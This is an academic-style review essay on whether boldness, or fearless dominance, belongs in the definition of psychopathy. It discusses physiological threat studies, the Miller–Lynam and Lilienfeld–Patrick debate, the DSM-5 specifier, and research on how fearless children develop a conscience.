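Grandiose narcissism also looks like boldness, because bold people and grandiose narcissists are both confident and like to lead. *Psychopathic boldness* divided narcissism into assertive extraversion (ambition, drive and a taste for leadership), antagonism (which includes entitlement and a readiness to exploit people), and a touchy, insecure side related to neuroticism. Boldness was strongly related to the first and only weakly related to the other two.

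A bold manager and a narcissistic one might both volunteer to run a failing project. If it succeeded and a colleague got the credit, the narcissist would be furious, while the bold manager might hardly mind. Boldness and narcissism aren't completely separate, though. Costello's team found that fearless dominance correlated at .21 with hubristic pride, the kind people report when they call themselves arrogant or conceited.

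Another possibility is that boldness measures a wish to be in charge. *Social dominance and multiple dimensions of psychopathology* describes an experiment on how people behave towards an interviewer. Most people yield a little when somebody acts dominantly towards them. People high in fearless dominance instead became more dominant when the interviewer was dominant, but not when the interviewer was submissive. They may care more about status than others do. But fear may be one reason most people yield, so bold people might stand firm because they are less afraid. The experiment cannot separate these explanations without a measure of fear.

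### Boldness and bodily reactions to threat

If boldness comes from a defence system that reacts weakly, bold people should sweat less than others while they wait for something unpleasant, and a threat should strengthen their startle blink less. *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task* (Bertoldi, Patrick and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier studies that support this. Benning's team found in 2005 that young men high in fearless dominance sweated less at unpleasant pictures, but not at pleasant or neutral ones. In 2011 Lilian Dindo and Fowles found that male students high in fearless dominance sweated less while waiting for a blast of noise. In 2013 Raúl López and colleagues linked the trait to weak fear conditioning. In other experiments, a threat disrupted bold people's performance on a mental task less than other people's.

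Bertoldi's study, much larger than most in this field, tested 1,082 twins and triplets from Los Angeles, aged nine or ten, whose parents had rated their boldness, meanness and disinhibition. The children went through three 12-second countdowns to a 105-decibel noise. Bolder children sweated less during the countdown, as the model predicts, but the correlation was only -.07. The correlation between boldness and sweating in response to the noise itself was -.06, which was not statistically significant.

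A correlation of -.07 is tiny. In a random pair of these children, the bolder one would have the weaker reaction about 52 times in 100. Among the boldest tenth, about 12 per cent would also be in the tenth that reacted least, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Twins tend to react alike, but the main analysis treated each child as a separate case, so the result is less secure than its p-value of .02 suggests. The team also measured anticipation in only the first four seconds of each countdown, so some of the response may have been to the numbers appearing. Ogloff had tried to avoid this problem with a longer countdown.

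Poor measurement explains part of the weakness. When two measures are unreliable, researchers can estimate the true correlation with this formula:

r(true) = r(observed) / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

The reliability of the parents' boldness ratings was .62, where 1 would be perfect. If the reliability of the skin measurement was .5, which is only a guess, the true correlation would still be small, at -.07 / √(.62 × .5), or about -.13.

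Bertoldi and colleagues also point out that measures of different kinds rarely correlate strongly. The startle study by Buckels and colleagues is an example. Boldness correlated at -.34 with how easily the 244 students said they were startled, but only at -.17 with the general strength of their blinks and at -.12 with startle potentiation, which was not statistically significant. The students' answers about being startled correlated only at about .17 with how hard they actually blinked, so the link between calling oneself bold and calling oneself hard to startle partly reflects how students see themselves.

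### Whether meanness is closer to low fear

The triarchic model gives fearlessness a secondary role in meanness, so boldness should be more strongly related to bodily reactions than meanness is. The evidence for this is inconsistent. In Buckels's study, startle potentiation correlated at -.16 with meanness, slightly more strongly than with boldness, but the difference of .04 means very little. A study would need six or seven thousand people to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

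The Los Angeles results depended on who rated the children. When parents did, meanness had practically no relation to sweating, either at the time or five years later. When the children rated themselves at fourteen or fifteen, those who had sweated less during the countdown tended to rate themselves as meaner (r = -.08). Their self-rated boldness had no such relation to sweating during the countdown, although the bolder ones had reacted less to the first noise (r = -.10). With so many combinations of trait, rater and measurement, a few weak correlations could easily arise by chance.

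Offender studies that use only the checklist's Factor 1 cannot settle the question, because Factor 1 combines interpersonal traits, which are closer to boldness, with affective traits, which are closer to meanness. Kozhuharova's pooled correlation of -.22 could come from either. Veit's study of fourteen violent offenders offers a little evidence for meanness, because weak conditioning was associated with the affective traits.

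A link between weak threat reactions and meanness would help Lykken fill the gap in his argument about callousness. If weak threat reactions were linked only to boldness, he would have explained why some people are brave, but not why some of those people are cruel.

### When the questionnaire and the body disagree

The implications of a weak correlation between boldness and threat reactions depend on its cause. Both may be poor measures of the same temperament, in which case researchers could combine several measures of each to get a better estimate, as Bertoldi and colleagues propose. A loud noise in a safe laboratory may also be too mild to reveal who would panic in a fire, so a more serious threat might produce a stronger correlation.

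Alternatively, boldness scores and skin responses may measure different things. A boldness score may mostly reflect confidence, assertiveness and learned behavior, while the skin response is an automatic reaction that the person knows little about. In that case, an average of the two would have no clear meaning.

Bertoldi's team found that parents' ratings of boldness at nine or ten predicted aggression at fourteen or fifteen, with a correlation of .11. Children who sweated less at the noise later showed slightly more non-aggressive rule-breaking, with a correlation of -.09 between sweating and rule-breaking. The team took this as a sign that the two measures capture different parts of fearlessness, perhaps social dominance in one case and a lack of anxiety in the other. But boldness also correlated with non-aggressive rule-breaking at .08, almost as strongly as sweating did, so the contrast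 is weak. Both measures predicted misconduct poorly.

Until researchers know why the correlation is so low, they cannot use a boldness questionnaire to find people with Lykken's low fear. Finding that bold people are kind and successful would not show that people with weak threat reactions are too. Lykken would not be refuted if boldness were unrelated to crime either, since many of the people he had in mind might get ordinary boldness scores. A bold man's bravery supports the low-fear hypothesis only if he has less fear, rather than more confidence in managing it.

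### Heroes and leaders

Lykken claimed that heroes and psychopaths share a temperament. If so, fearless people should perform more heroic acts than others, and something in their upbringing should determine which of them become heroes and which become criminals.

Sarah Smith and colleagues tested the first prediction in 2013. Real heroism is too rare to study easily, so they asked people how often they had done each of thirty fairly common risky or helpful acts, such as trying to break up a fight or helping a distressed stranger. Fearless dominance was the psychopathic trait most closely related to these acts. Costello's team later used the same list and found a correlation of .26 with the Fearlessness subscale.

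The result fits Lykken's claim, but other explanations fit too. In Costello's sample, people who reported more heroic acts also reported more antisocial behaviour. One temperament might lead to both, or some people might just be in situations where both are possible more often. For example, a man who spends his evenings in rough bars has more fights to break up than one who stays at home. Bold people also think well of themselves, so they may remember their good deeds more readily.

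Other studies relied less on people's accounts of their own good deeds. Lilienfeld and colleagues asked presidential biographers to rate the personalities of American presidents. Presidents rated higher on fearless dominance also got better ratings from historians for leadership, persuading the public and managing crises. But biographers know how a presidency turned out, and may see a successful president as bold because he succeeded. In a large survey, Lilienfeld's team found that people with dangerous jobs, including police officers, lifeguards, bobsledders and fireworks technicians, scored higher on fearless dominance. They may choose the work because they are fearless, or lose their fear by doing it.

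Heroism may not even require fearlessness, as Levenson's findings suggest. A frightened person may run into a burning house because a child is inside.

The second prediction is more distinctive, and Costello and colleagues tested it directly. Lykken thought that a fearless child who cannot be held back by guilt or fear might still behave well out of pride, if warm parents had taught him to see himself as a good person. In statistical terms, pride should change the effect of fearlessness:

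Behaviour = a + b(fearlessness) + c(pride) + d(fearlessness × pride)

The last term matters most. If Lykken was right, d should be negative for antisocial behaviour, because fearlessness would do less harm in proud people, and positive for heroism.

Neither self-esteem nor remembered good parenting significantly changed the relation between fearlessness and antisocial behaviour. Authentic pride appeared to make fearless people slightly more antisocial, but the effect missed the strict threshold (p < .005) that the team had set because it was running so many tests. Pride and parenting did not strengthen the relation between fearlessness and heroic acts either. The only clear positive results were for inspiring leadership, which was more strongly related to fearless dominance in people with high self-esteem and in people who scored high on a second pride scale. These effects explained an extra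 2 to 4 per cent of the differences in leadership between people.

The leadership result is open to doubt because people rated their own leadership, and confident, self-satisfied people may overestimate how much they inspire their staff. The failures are also inconclusive, partly because the participants, whose average age was 39, had to remember how their parents had treated them decades earlier. A sample of 339 ordinary adults would also contain only about eight people at least two standard deviations above average in fearlessness, and Lykken's theory is about children at that extreme. A fair test would follow such children from an early age and observe their parents.

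Boldness seems to be useful at work only under some conditions. Kranefeld and Blickle (2022), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly?*, studied 477 employees, each paired with a coworker. Political skill, the ability to understand and influence colleagues, affected how boldness related to performance in an employee's main tasks, in helping the workplace run smoothly and in adapting to change. It also affected whether bold employees did things that harmed their employer or colleagues. Meanness and disinhibition, by contrast, were associated with more of this behaviour.

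Kranefeld and Blickle concluded that boldness is linked to career success when the other psychopathic traits are absent. A fraudster might have the same confidence and political skill as a good manager but use them to steal from the firm. The study doesn't show that boldness causes success, because success at work can also make a timid person more confident.

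## Whether boldness belongs to psychopathy

The invented bomb-disposal officer and fraudster have the same high boldness score, although only the fraudster harms anyone, which makes boldness an odd symptom of a disorder. In *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network*, Miller and Lynam (2011) pooled 61 samples from 49 publications that had used the PPI. They tested whether each of its two factors relates to other traits and to behaviour as a part of psychopathy should. Self-centred impulsivity did, but fearless dominance, the PPI's version of boldness, mostly did not.

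Set out in steps, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The core features of a disorder tend to occur in the same people.
2. They predict the harm that the disorder does.
3. They are maladaptive, meaning that they make life go worse for the person or for others.
4. Boldness barely correlates with the rest of psychopathy, barely predicts harm, and mostly goes with good adjustment.
5. So boldness is not a core feature of psychopathy.

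Fearless dominance had almost no correlation with self-centred impulsivity and at best a modest one with the PCL-R. Its correlations with antisocial behaviour and substance abuse were negligible, and high scorers tended to be outgoing, calm and free of depression. One of its larger correlations, .47, was with sensation seeking, a taste for novelty and risk that psychologists have long associated with psychopathy. Miller and Lynam attributed this correlation to the extraversion and emotional stability that the two scales share.

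In *An examination of the Triarchic Model of psychopathy's nomological network*, Sleep, Weiss and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of boldness, meanness and disinhibition and found much the same. Meanness and disinhibition were strongly related to other psychopathy measures and to antisocial conduct. Boldness was related most strongly to signs of good adjustment and only weakly to antisocial conduct. Miller and Lynam were co-authors, so the finding does not come from an independent team, but it extends the result to the triarchic model.

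Patrick, Benning and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy*, a reply that Lilienfeld led, dispute nearly every step.

### Whether the features occur together

If psychopathy is a syndrome whose features share a cause, as fever, cough and aching muscles do in influenza, those features should correlate. Boldness does not show the expected correlations. Murphy, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Are Fearless Dominance Traits Superfluous in Operationalizing Psychopathy?*, studied 1,565 American offenders, about half in prison and half in court-ordered residential drug treatment. Fearless dominance correlated with self-centred impulsivity at -.06. On triarchic scales made from PPI items, boldness correlated with disinhibition at -.23 and had no significant relation to meanness.

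Patrick and colleagues instead see psychopathy as a combination of largely separate traits, which occupational psychologists call a compound trait. A good goalkeeper, for example, needs height and quick reactions, even if tall people are no quicker than short ones. On this view, we can infer from the absence of a correlation between the traits how rare the combination is, but not whether boldness is part of it.

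The correlation test also excludes more than Miller and Lynam want. Among Murphy's offenders, Coldheartedness had no significant correlation with self-centred impulsivity either, yet Miller and Lynam call coldheartedness central to traditional descriptions of psychopathy and regret that researchers so often leave it out. Triarchic meanness does correlate with disinhibition, at .35, but Sleep and colleagues found that the two were hard to tell apart by what they predicted. A strict use of the first premise might therefore leave only one broad antisocial trait, which the meanness and disinhibition scales both measure.

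Another test of whether a trait belongs to a disorder is whether it correlates with established measures of that disorder. Across studies, fearless dominance correlates with Factor 1 of the PCL-R at between .20 and .45, mostly near the bottom of that range, and more weakly with Factor 2. Lilienfeld's side attributes the weak correlations to how the PCL-R was developed. Hare chose its items by studying prisoners, so bold people who stay out of prison could not influence which items he kept.

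Other questionnaires give higher figures. In five studies with 1,274 participants, fearless dominance correlated at .53 with the interpersonal and affective part of Hare's own self-report scale, and at .40 with the part about an antisocial lifestyle. Its correlations with the Elemental Psychopathy Assessment, a questionnaire that Miller and Lynam helped to develop, ranged from .46 to .57. In 2016 Lilienfeld's team pooled 32 samples with 10,693 participants, leaving out the PCL-R and measures derived from it. The average correlation between boldness and psychopathy was .39, or .44 for well-validated measures alone. The team found no good evidence that boldness was less closely related to psychopathy than meanness or disinhibition were.

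The average correlation of .39 depends heavily on which questionnaires it includes. Some contain statements about confidence, calm and thrill-seeking, so they are bound to correlate with a boldness scale. Hare's self-report scale correlates at .31 with triarchic boldness, while a scale by Levenson that contains almost no such statements correlates at -.01. Leaving out the PCL-R also removed the most widely used measure that gives a low figure.

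The overlap in content is still informative, because the people who wrote these questionnaires were trying to describe psychopaths and kept writing items about nerve and self-assurance. Miller and Lynam's own instrument has scales for self-assurance, invulnerability and thrill-seeking. Experts' Big Five profile of the typical psychopath correlated with fearless dominance at about .5. So the .39 is decent evidence about what psychologists mean by "psychopathy", but poor evidence that boldness and callousness occur together in actual people.

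### Whether boldness predicts harm

The second premise matters most to Miller and Lynam. They think psychopathy attracts so much clinical and scientific interest because it is linked to crime, violence and reoffending. On that view, there is little reason to treat a trait without those links as central to psychopathy.

Patrick and colleagues reply that nobody should expect boldness to predict crime by itself, since other parts of the PPI measure the parts of psychopathy that do. They also list some harmful correlates of boldness. Among offenders, fearless dominance correlated at .26 with proactive aggression, which is planned and aimed at some gain. Its correlation with aggression in response to provocation was .13 and not significant. In another study, fearless dominance was associated with the aggression that clinicians observed over about a month.

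Two other studies also suggest that boldness is only weakly related to antisocial behavior. In Murphy's study, fearless dominance improved the prediction of the PCL-R's antisocial items by about 3 percentage points. Bertoldi's team followed a group of children and found that boldness was weakly linked to later aggression.

All of these effects are small, and several come from single studies that one side chose because they helped its case, so the pooled results deserve more weight. But Sleep's team also reports a small relation rather than none. The two sides therefore largely agree on the facts and disagree about whether a small relation is enough to count boldness as part of psychopathy.

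They also have different harms in mind. A fraudster who cheats fifty couples out of their savings but is never reported scores zero on a count of arrests, as the bomb-disposal officer does. Patrick and colleagues complain that Miller and Lynam's psychopath, who is disagreeable and reckless but not bold, would make a hopeless con artist and an unattractive short-term partner. If boldness makes people more dangerous, it probably does so when the victim has to trust the offender first. Murphy and colleagues therefore call for research on specific behaviours, such as confidence tricks, sexual exploitation and leading a gang. For now, most of the evidence on harm comes from the kinds of misconduct for which charm is least useful.

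### Whether a disorder can include a strength

Hypomania, a milder form of mania, is a counterexample to the third premise. Patrick and colleagues describe a questionnaire about hypomanic thinking that includes a factor for feelings of triumph over fear. High scorers on that factor had more hypomanic symptoms (r = .26), but they also reported more well-being (r = .29) and slightly less depression, and no clinician would conclude from this that feeling wonderful is unrelated to hypomania.

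The comparison with hypomania refutes the general rule that every part of a disorder must be maladaptive, but it gives weaker support for including boldness in psychopathy. In hypomania, elation helps cause the harm, as when a man who is sure that nothing can go wrong spends his savings in a week. To complete the parallel, someone would have to show that boldness also helps cause the harm in psychopathy.

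The third premise, that a link with good functioning is enough to disqualify a trait, would also exclude some of the checklist's Factor 1. People who score high on Factor 1 tend to have less anxiety and depression. In a study of managers in training for leadership, Babiak, Neumann and Hare found that those with higher PCL-R scores got worse ratings for their management style and as team players, but better ones for communication, creativity and strategic thinking.

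Patrick and colleagues suspect that the argument is nearly circular, because a researcher who defines psychopathy as purely maladaptive will treat any evidence that boldness is useful as evidence that it isn't part of psychopathy. This criticism is fair, but a definition that includes adaptive traits also needs a rule for which ones to include. For example, Cleckley's patients had good intelligence as well as poise, and few people propose counting intelligence as a symptom.

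The two sides also read Cleckley's "mask" differently. Miller and Lynam point out that Cleckley thought the mask hid a severe disturbance, whereas people with high fearless dominance show no sign of one. But the boldness scale measures only the mask. In the invented scores, the fraudster's victims see his boldness (48), which conceals his meanness (36). The officer is equally bold, but her boldness conceals nothing, so it is not a mask.

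### What clinicians recognise

Lilienfeld's side relies heavily on a long clinical tradition. The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described charming swindlers. William and Joan McCord, who put lovelessness and lack of guilt at the centre of psychopathy, still thought that most observers would find little anxiety or inner conflict in psychopaths. Hare wrote that psychopaths are often witty and entertaining. Patrick and colleagues admit that clinical lore is fallible. One reason for caution is that clinicians more readily remember charming patients who fooled them than sullen patients who did not.

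Cristina Crego and Thomas Widiger had members of the public rate the patients in Cleckley's fifteen case histories on his criteria. Berg, Lilienfeld and Sellbom (2017), in *The Role of Boldness in Psychopathy*, report that superficial charm ranked fifth among eighteen features, averaging 4.15 out of 5. The raters also judged the patients to be low in anxiety, sociable, assertive and fond of excitement. Boldness therefore appears in the case histories as well as in Cleckley's summary of them. The raters had only his written accounts, so they could confirm how he saw the patients but not whether his descriptions were accurate.

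Cleckley did not think his patients especially cruel, so a definition that kept strictly to his description would have to drop extreme meanness, which his admirers rarely want to do. Lilienfeld and colleagues observe that prominent scholars have denied a central place to each of the three triarchic traits. Miller and Lynam reject boldness, Cleckley's cases lack severe meanness, and David Cooke and colleagues have treated disinhibition as a consequence of psychopathy or as something that merely accompanies it.

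Berg and colleagues then tested which traits today's clinicians associate with psychopathy. They wrote three short descriptions of a man called John. The bold John is charming, poised, calm under pressure and fond of physical risk. The disinhibited John is rash, irresponsible and short-tempered. The mean John is callous and insults people to provoke them. The researchers showed these descriptions, and every combination of them, to 228 clinical psychology professionals and graduate students, who rated from 1 to 5 how closely each John resembled a classic psychopath and how closely he resembled someone with ASPD.

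| Other traits in the description | Psychopathy, without boldness | Psychopathy, with boldness | ASPD, without boldness | ASPD, with boldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.20 | – | 1.42 |
| Disinhibition | 2.16 | 3.00 | 2.49 | 2.41 |
| Meanness | 3.34 | 3.73 | 2.86 | 2.73 |
| Both | 3.50 | 3.98 | 3.23 | 3.18 |

Adding boldness always increased the resemblance to psychopathy, by about half to one standard deviation, but never increased the resemblance to antisocial personality disorder (ASPD). On its own, boldness looked about as psychopathic as disinhibition, and meanness looked far more psychopathic than either.

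An earlier survey by Miller, Lynam and two colleagues had a different result. They gave academic clinical psychologists a Big Five profile of each trait, and the psychologists thought the bold profile less like psychopathy than either of the others. Berg and colleagues object that this survey presented each trait alone, whereas nobody claims that boldness is enough for psychopathy. But their own participants also rated the traits alone and put boldness level with disinhibition, so the objection does not fully explain the difference. The wording may explain it, because Berg and colleagues describe their bold character, John, as "charming". Superficial charm is on both Cleckley's list and Hare's, so a clinician who had learned either list would recognise it at once.

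Berg and colleagues had also suggested that the traits have a special effect in combination, but the ratings don't show that boldness adds more when meanness is present. Boldness added 0.84 to John's rating when he was disinhibited, 0.39 when he was mean, and 0.48 when he was both. It may have added less when he was mean because a rating that is already high has less room to rise, and because the description of the mean John mentions that he would enjoy a high-speed car chase, which already makes him a little fearless.

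Three quarters of the participants had never published an article on psychopathy, and how much they thought they knew about it was unrelated to how much they actually knew (r = .02). The main results were much the same among those who had published. Seeing all seven versions of John might have encouraged participants to raise their ratings whenever the description grew longer, but then their ASPD ratings should have risen too.

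### Telling psychopathy from ASPD

The last two columns of the table bear on what may be the best argument for keeping boldness in the definition of psychopathy. Patrick and colleagues warn that if psychopathy is only meanness and disinhibition, it becomes hard to distinguish from ASPD, and the two labels would apply to much the same people.

Venables, Hall and Patrick tested whether boldness belongs to psychopathy in a 2014 study of more than 300 men who were in prison or had problems with drugs or alcohol. Murphy and colleagues report that boldness helped predict the men's PCL-R scores even after the researchers controlled for meanness and disinhibition, and that it helped most with the interpersonal items. It did not help predict ASPD.

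Murphy's study repeated this with far more people. The researchers predicted each offender's score from two of the triarchic traits, then added the third and measured how much the prediction improved. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity. The table shows it for men, as a percentage of the variation in each score.

| Trait added last | PCL-R total | Interpersonal items | ASPD symptoms |
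|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Meanness | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Disinhibition | 3 | 0 | 6 |

In these men, meanness added more to the prediction of ASPD than to that of psychopathy, although it might be expected to separate psychopaths from ordinary rule-breakers. Only boldness added more to the prediction of psychopathy, as measured by the checklist. Results with the original PPI scales were similar, with fearless dominance adding 6 per cent to the prediction of the PCL-R total and 2 per cent to that of ASPD symptoms.

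The percentages are small partly because the three traits together predict PCL-R totals weakly. They explained only about 12 per cent of the differences in men's totals, so boldness accounts for a large part of what the questionnaire could predict. The questionnaire relies on a prisoner's answers about himself and the PCL-R on a trained rater's judgement of him, which are very different kinds of evidence.

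It is less clear what the extra 5 per cent consists of. Patrick and colleagues think the checklist captures boldness mainly through two items, glib charm and a grandiose sense of self-worth. If so, the result may mean only that confident men strike an interviewer as glib and grandiose. Murphy and colleagues say their analysis can show how far the leading measures already include boldness, but not whether they should.

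Among the roughly 260 women in the sample, boldness added almost nothing to the prediction of the PCL-R total and 2 or 3 per cent to the prediction of the interpersonal items. Murphy and colleagues had not predicted a difference between the sexes and want to see it replicated. They suggest that people may tolerate a dominant manner less in women, so that it helps women less in getting what they want, or that the questionnaire measures boldness poorly in women. If the difference is real, the claim that boldness belongs to psychopathy would have to be limited to men.

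### Boldness in combination

A natural compromise is that boldness is harmless by itself but makes a callous person more dangerous. A timid man who cares about nobody may do little with his indifference, while a bold one will walk up to a stranger's door. This could reconcile a correlation of about zero between boldness and harm with the clinicians' sense that boldness matters. A simple equation shows how:

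harm = m + b × m

Here m is meanness and b is boldness. On both scales, 0 is average and 2 is well above average. Suppose the two traits are independent. For a person with m = 2, raising b from 0 to 1 doubles harm from 2 to 4. The next table adds an unusually kind person, with m = -2. Negative harm means less harm than average.

| | b = -1 | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean person (m = 2) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
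| Kind person (m = -2) | 0 | -2 | -4 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row does not change, so a researcher who looked only at boldness and harm would find no correlation. Miller and Lynam's finding therefore does not rule out the compromise.

As the middle row shows, however, the correlation is zero only because boldness makes kind people less harmful by as much as it makes mean people more harmful. This is conceivable, since a kind and bold person might break up a fight that a kind and timid one would avoid. But most measures of harm count bad acts, and someone who has never committed one can't score any lower. If boldness made mean people more harmful and didn't affect kind people, the bottom row would read -1, 0 and 1, and boldness would predict harm. If the traits followed a bell curve and were measured perfectly, the correlation would be about .33. Miller and Lynam should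 have found a correlation that large in their pooled samples. Either the combination of boldness and meanness has a much weaker effect than in this example, or boldness also prevents some harm.

Researchers can test for such an effect by multiplying each person's two scores and checking whether the product improves the prediction. Patrick and colleagues concede in a footnote that the tests published up to then, which combined fearless dominance with self-centred impulsivity, had found no such effect for diagnoses, personality or bodily reactions. Two studies from 2016, one by Gatner, Douglas and Hart and the other led by Colin Vize, combined boldness with disinhibition and found no significant effect on emotional problems or antisocial behaviour. Vize's team concluded that it was time to stop treating boldness as essential to psychopathy. Berg and colleagues mention some studies more favourable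 to the compromise, including one from 2013 by Smith, Edens and McDermott, but only the null results have recurred.

Berg and colleagues answer that the 2016 studies looked only at bad outcomes, which the healthy-looking part of psychopathy should not be expected to predict. They would prefer tests on leadership, heroism, sexual risk-taking and grandiose narcissism. This is a reasonable defence of boldness as a mask, but it means giving up the compromise, which was that boldness makes bad outcomes worse in people with the other traits. Gatner's team did find that among students boldness helped to predict risky behaviour beyond what meanness and disinhibition predicted, but boldness can make that separate contribution without combining with the other traits.

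A better explanation for the null results is that these effects are hard to detect. In the equation above, the product accounts for half the differences in harm, which even a small study would detect. A more realistic effect might account for 1 per cent, and a study would need about 780 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If each questionnaire had a reliability of .8, the product of the two scores would have a reliability of only about .64, and the study would need about 1,200 people. The 2016 studies also tested the product of boldness and disinhibition, while the example of the man at the door concerns meanness. A large study of boldness and meanness that included fraud and exploitation among its outcomes would be a much fairer test than any of these.

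Psychopathy could still be a combination of traits even if every such test failed. "Tall, dark and handsome" describes a real combination, although height doesn't affect hair colour. "Psychopathy" would then describe people who have several separate traits at once, each with the same effects it would have alone. But a researcher could learn as much from the three separate scores, and there would be nothing to discover about psychopathy beyond them.

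### The specifier in DSM-5

The American Psychiatric Association took a middle position in DSM-5, published in 2013. Section III of the manual, which contains proposals for further study, includes an alternative model of personality disorders. In this model, a clinician who diagnoses ASPD can add the specifier "with psychopathic features" for people who lack anxiety or fear and have "a bold interpersonal style that may mask maladaptive behaviors". The standard ASPD diagnosis, in the main part of the manual, has no such specifier.

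Either side can claim the DSM-5 psychopathy specifier as a victory. Murphy and colleagues cite it as a sign that boldness is an important element of psychopathy. But Lynam and Miller had written in their 2012 reply to Lilienfeld's team that fearless dominance was at best a specifier, which is how the manual treats it. They hold that an impulsive and highly antisocial person can be psychopathic while also being fearful, withdrawn and submissive. The manual instead uses boldness to distinguish the psychopathic cases within ASPD, which is close to how Patrick and colleagues wanted to use it.

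Studies of psychopathic prisoners suggest why a specifier is attractive. Brian Hicks and colleagues sorted prisoners with high PCL-R scores by personality and found two groups, one emotionally stable and one aggressive and easily upset. The stable group scored .88 of a standard deviation higher on estimated fearless dominance, but the researchers estimated it from the same personality scales they had used to form the groups, so some gap was almost guaranteed. A second team largely avoided this problem by using only the Social Potency subscale, and primary and secondary psychopaths still differed by .55 of a standard deviation. Both bold and anxious people can therefore score high on the checklist, and a specifier lets a clinician record which kind a person is.

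The specifier's weakness is that a person must first qualify for ASPD. The idea of a mask seems most apt for a fraudster who is bold and callous but plans carefully and pays his bills. He might not be impulsive or irresponsible enough for the diagnosis, in which case nobody would consider the specifier.

### Facts and definitions

Patrick and colleagues end their reply by insisting that data, not fiat, should decide the matter. Earlier in the reply, they allow that neither side may be "right", because each interprets the evidence through a different idea of what psychopathy is. The earlier point is closer to the truth, since both sides already accept that boldness is largely independent of disinhibition, that it mostly accompanies good adjustment, and that it has at most a small relation to recorded misconduct. More studies of these points would make the figures more precise but would not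 bring the two sides much closer.

Several empirical questions remain open: whether boldness makes callous people more successful at exploiting others, whether the difference between men and women is real, and whether bold psychopaths respond to punishment or treatment differently from anxious ones with the same checklist score. A difference in response would be a practical reason to distinguish the two groups, whatever they were called.

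Lilienfeld and colleagues think the field has been describing two "species" of person under one label. Both are disagreeable and unreliable, but only one is also assertive, calm and adventurous. Which of them should be called psychopathic is a choice. A parole board that wants to predict reoffending loses little by ignoring boldness, but someone who trains bank staff to recognise confidence tricksters would be unwise to ignore it. Commercial and professional interests may make each side less willing to change its position, since Lilienfeld received royalties from the revised PPI and Miller and Lynam had a rival questionnaire.

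If boldness is part of the definition of psychopathy, the low-fear hypothesis becomes partly true by definition, and a researcher who selects people for being bold and then finds them calm has discovered very little. Leaving boldness out makes the hypothesis worth testing, because it can then be wrong. Lykken's supporters therefore have a reason to want evidence from a measure that contains little boldness. The pooled correlation of -.22 between Factor 1 and reactions to threat is evidence of this kind, because the PCL-R captures boldness only weakly.

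The same figure allows a rough check of whether the same weakness of fear could underlie both boldness and callousness, as Lykken supposed. Patrick and colleagues pooled the startle studies and found that fearless dominance correlated at -.17 with the strengthening of the blink under threat. If weak reactions to threat were the only link between fearless dominance and Factor 1, and the blink measured those reactions perfectly, the two traits should correlate at the product of their correlations with the blink, .17 × .22, or about .037. The actual correlation is .20 or more. But the blink is a crude measure. If it correlated at only .4 with the true strength of a person's reaction, the expected correlation would be .037 / .4², or about .23, which is near the bottom of the observed range. A single cause is therefore possible, but the traits might also correlate because people who sound confident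 score higher on both measures.

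## Whether concern for others depends on fear

A six-year-old girl sees her little brother stuck at the top of a climbing frame. She knows she is supposed to look after him, she can see that he is frightened, and she wants him to get down safely. Someone could have any one of these without the others. So the claim that concern for others depends on fear could mean that people need fear to learn rules, to recognise or share another person's fear, or to want others to fare well. Lykken's argument is mostly about rules. Even if he was right that people need fear to learn them, a fearless girl might still care what happens to her brother.

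### Learning rules without fear

Lykken assumed that ordinary parents socialise their children largely through punishment. Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist at the University of Iowa, studied whether fearless children learn better in some other way. Her 1995 study covered 103 toddlers, aged about two to three and a half, and their mothers. She judged the children's fearfulness by how they reacted to unfamiliar people and slightly risky activities, and watched how their mothers got them to tidy up and to leave attractive toys alone. Her main test of conscience was whether a child still obeyed after the mother left the room. When she tested the children again at about four and five, she added games that were hard to win without cheating.

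The fearful toddlers developed stronger consciences if their mothers used gentle discipline, with explanations and little force. Gentle discipline made little difference to the fearless toddlers, who developed stronger consciences if they had a secure bond with a mother who responded to them warmly.

Kochanska's explanation is that a mild rebuke makes a fearful child just uneasy enough to remember it, but hardly bothers a fearless one. Harsher punishment might only make the fearless child angry. He can still learn the rules if he enjoys his mother's company and wants to please her.

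In 2000 Kochanska and Don Fowles, who had applied Gray's theory of brain systems to psychopathy, studied the same children again, using skin conductance in place of observed fearfulness. Gentle discipline predicted conscience in the children who sweated readily, and a secure bond predicted it in those who did not. The skin conductance measure links her work to the experiments on offenders' sweating palms, but the study is not an independent replication because it used the same children. In 2007 her team reported broadly similar results from two new groups of about a hundred families each.

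These studies support Lykken's view that ordinary discipline works badly on fearless children. They also suggest that children can learn rules without much fear, because some of the fearless ones learned them well. But most of Kochanska's fearless children were probably much less extreme than the ones Lykken had in mind, since a typical group of 103 toddlers would include only two or three who were at least two standard deviations less fearful than average. The studies also don't prove that a mother's warmth produces a conscience. It is easier for a mother to be warm to an affectionate child, and his affection might also be why he obeys her.

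### Fear and affection together

In 2019 the psychologists Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner made this kind of affection half of their explanation of callous-unemotional traits. The two risk factors in their Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward (STAR) model are low fear and little pleasure in closeness to other people. *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning* explains that low fear makes it harder for a child to learn from punishment or another child's tears that his behaviour is harmful.

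A child with only one of the risk factors still has a reason to behave well, as the table shows.

| | Enjoys closeness | Gets little from closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fear | Learns from punishment and from affection | Learns mainly from punishment |
| Low fear | Learns mainly from affection | Learns little from either, and has the highest risk of callousness |

On this model, Lykken described only half of the problem. A fearless boy who loves being cuddled will mind when his sister stops playing with him because he hit her, but one who gets nothing from her company will not. This could explain why Frick and colleagues found only a weak link between fearlessness and callousness in children seen at clinics, since many of the fearless children would have been affectionate.

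Early tests favour the model. In 2021 Waller, Wagner and colleagues reported that fearlessness and low affiliation at the age of three each helped predict callous-unemotional behaviour at five in several hundred twins from the Boston area. A team led by Beatriz Domínguez-Álvarez also found support for both risk factors in a large sample of Spanish preschoolers. However, both studies relied on parents' reports of callousness, and neither was an experiment, so they cannot establish that fearlessness or low affiliation causes it.

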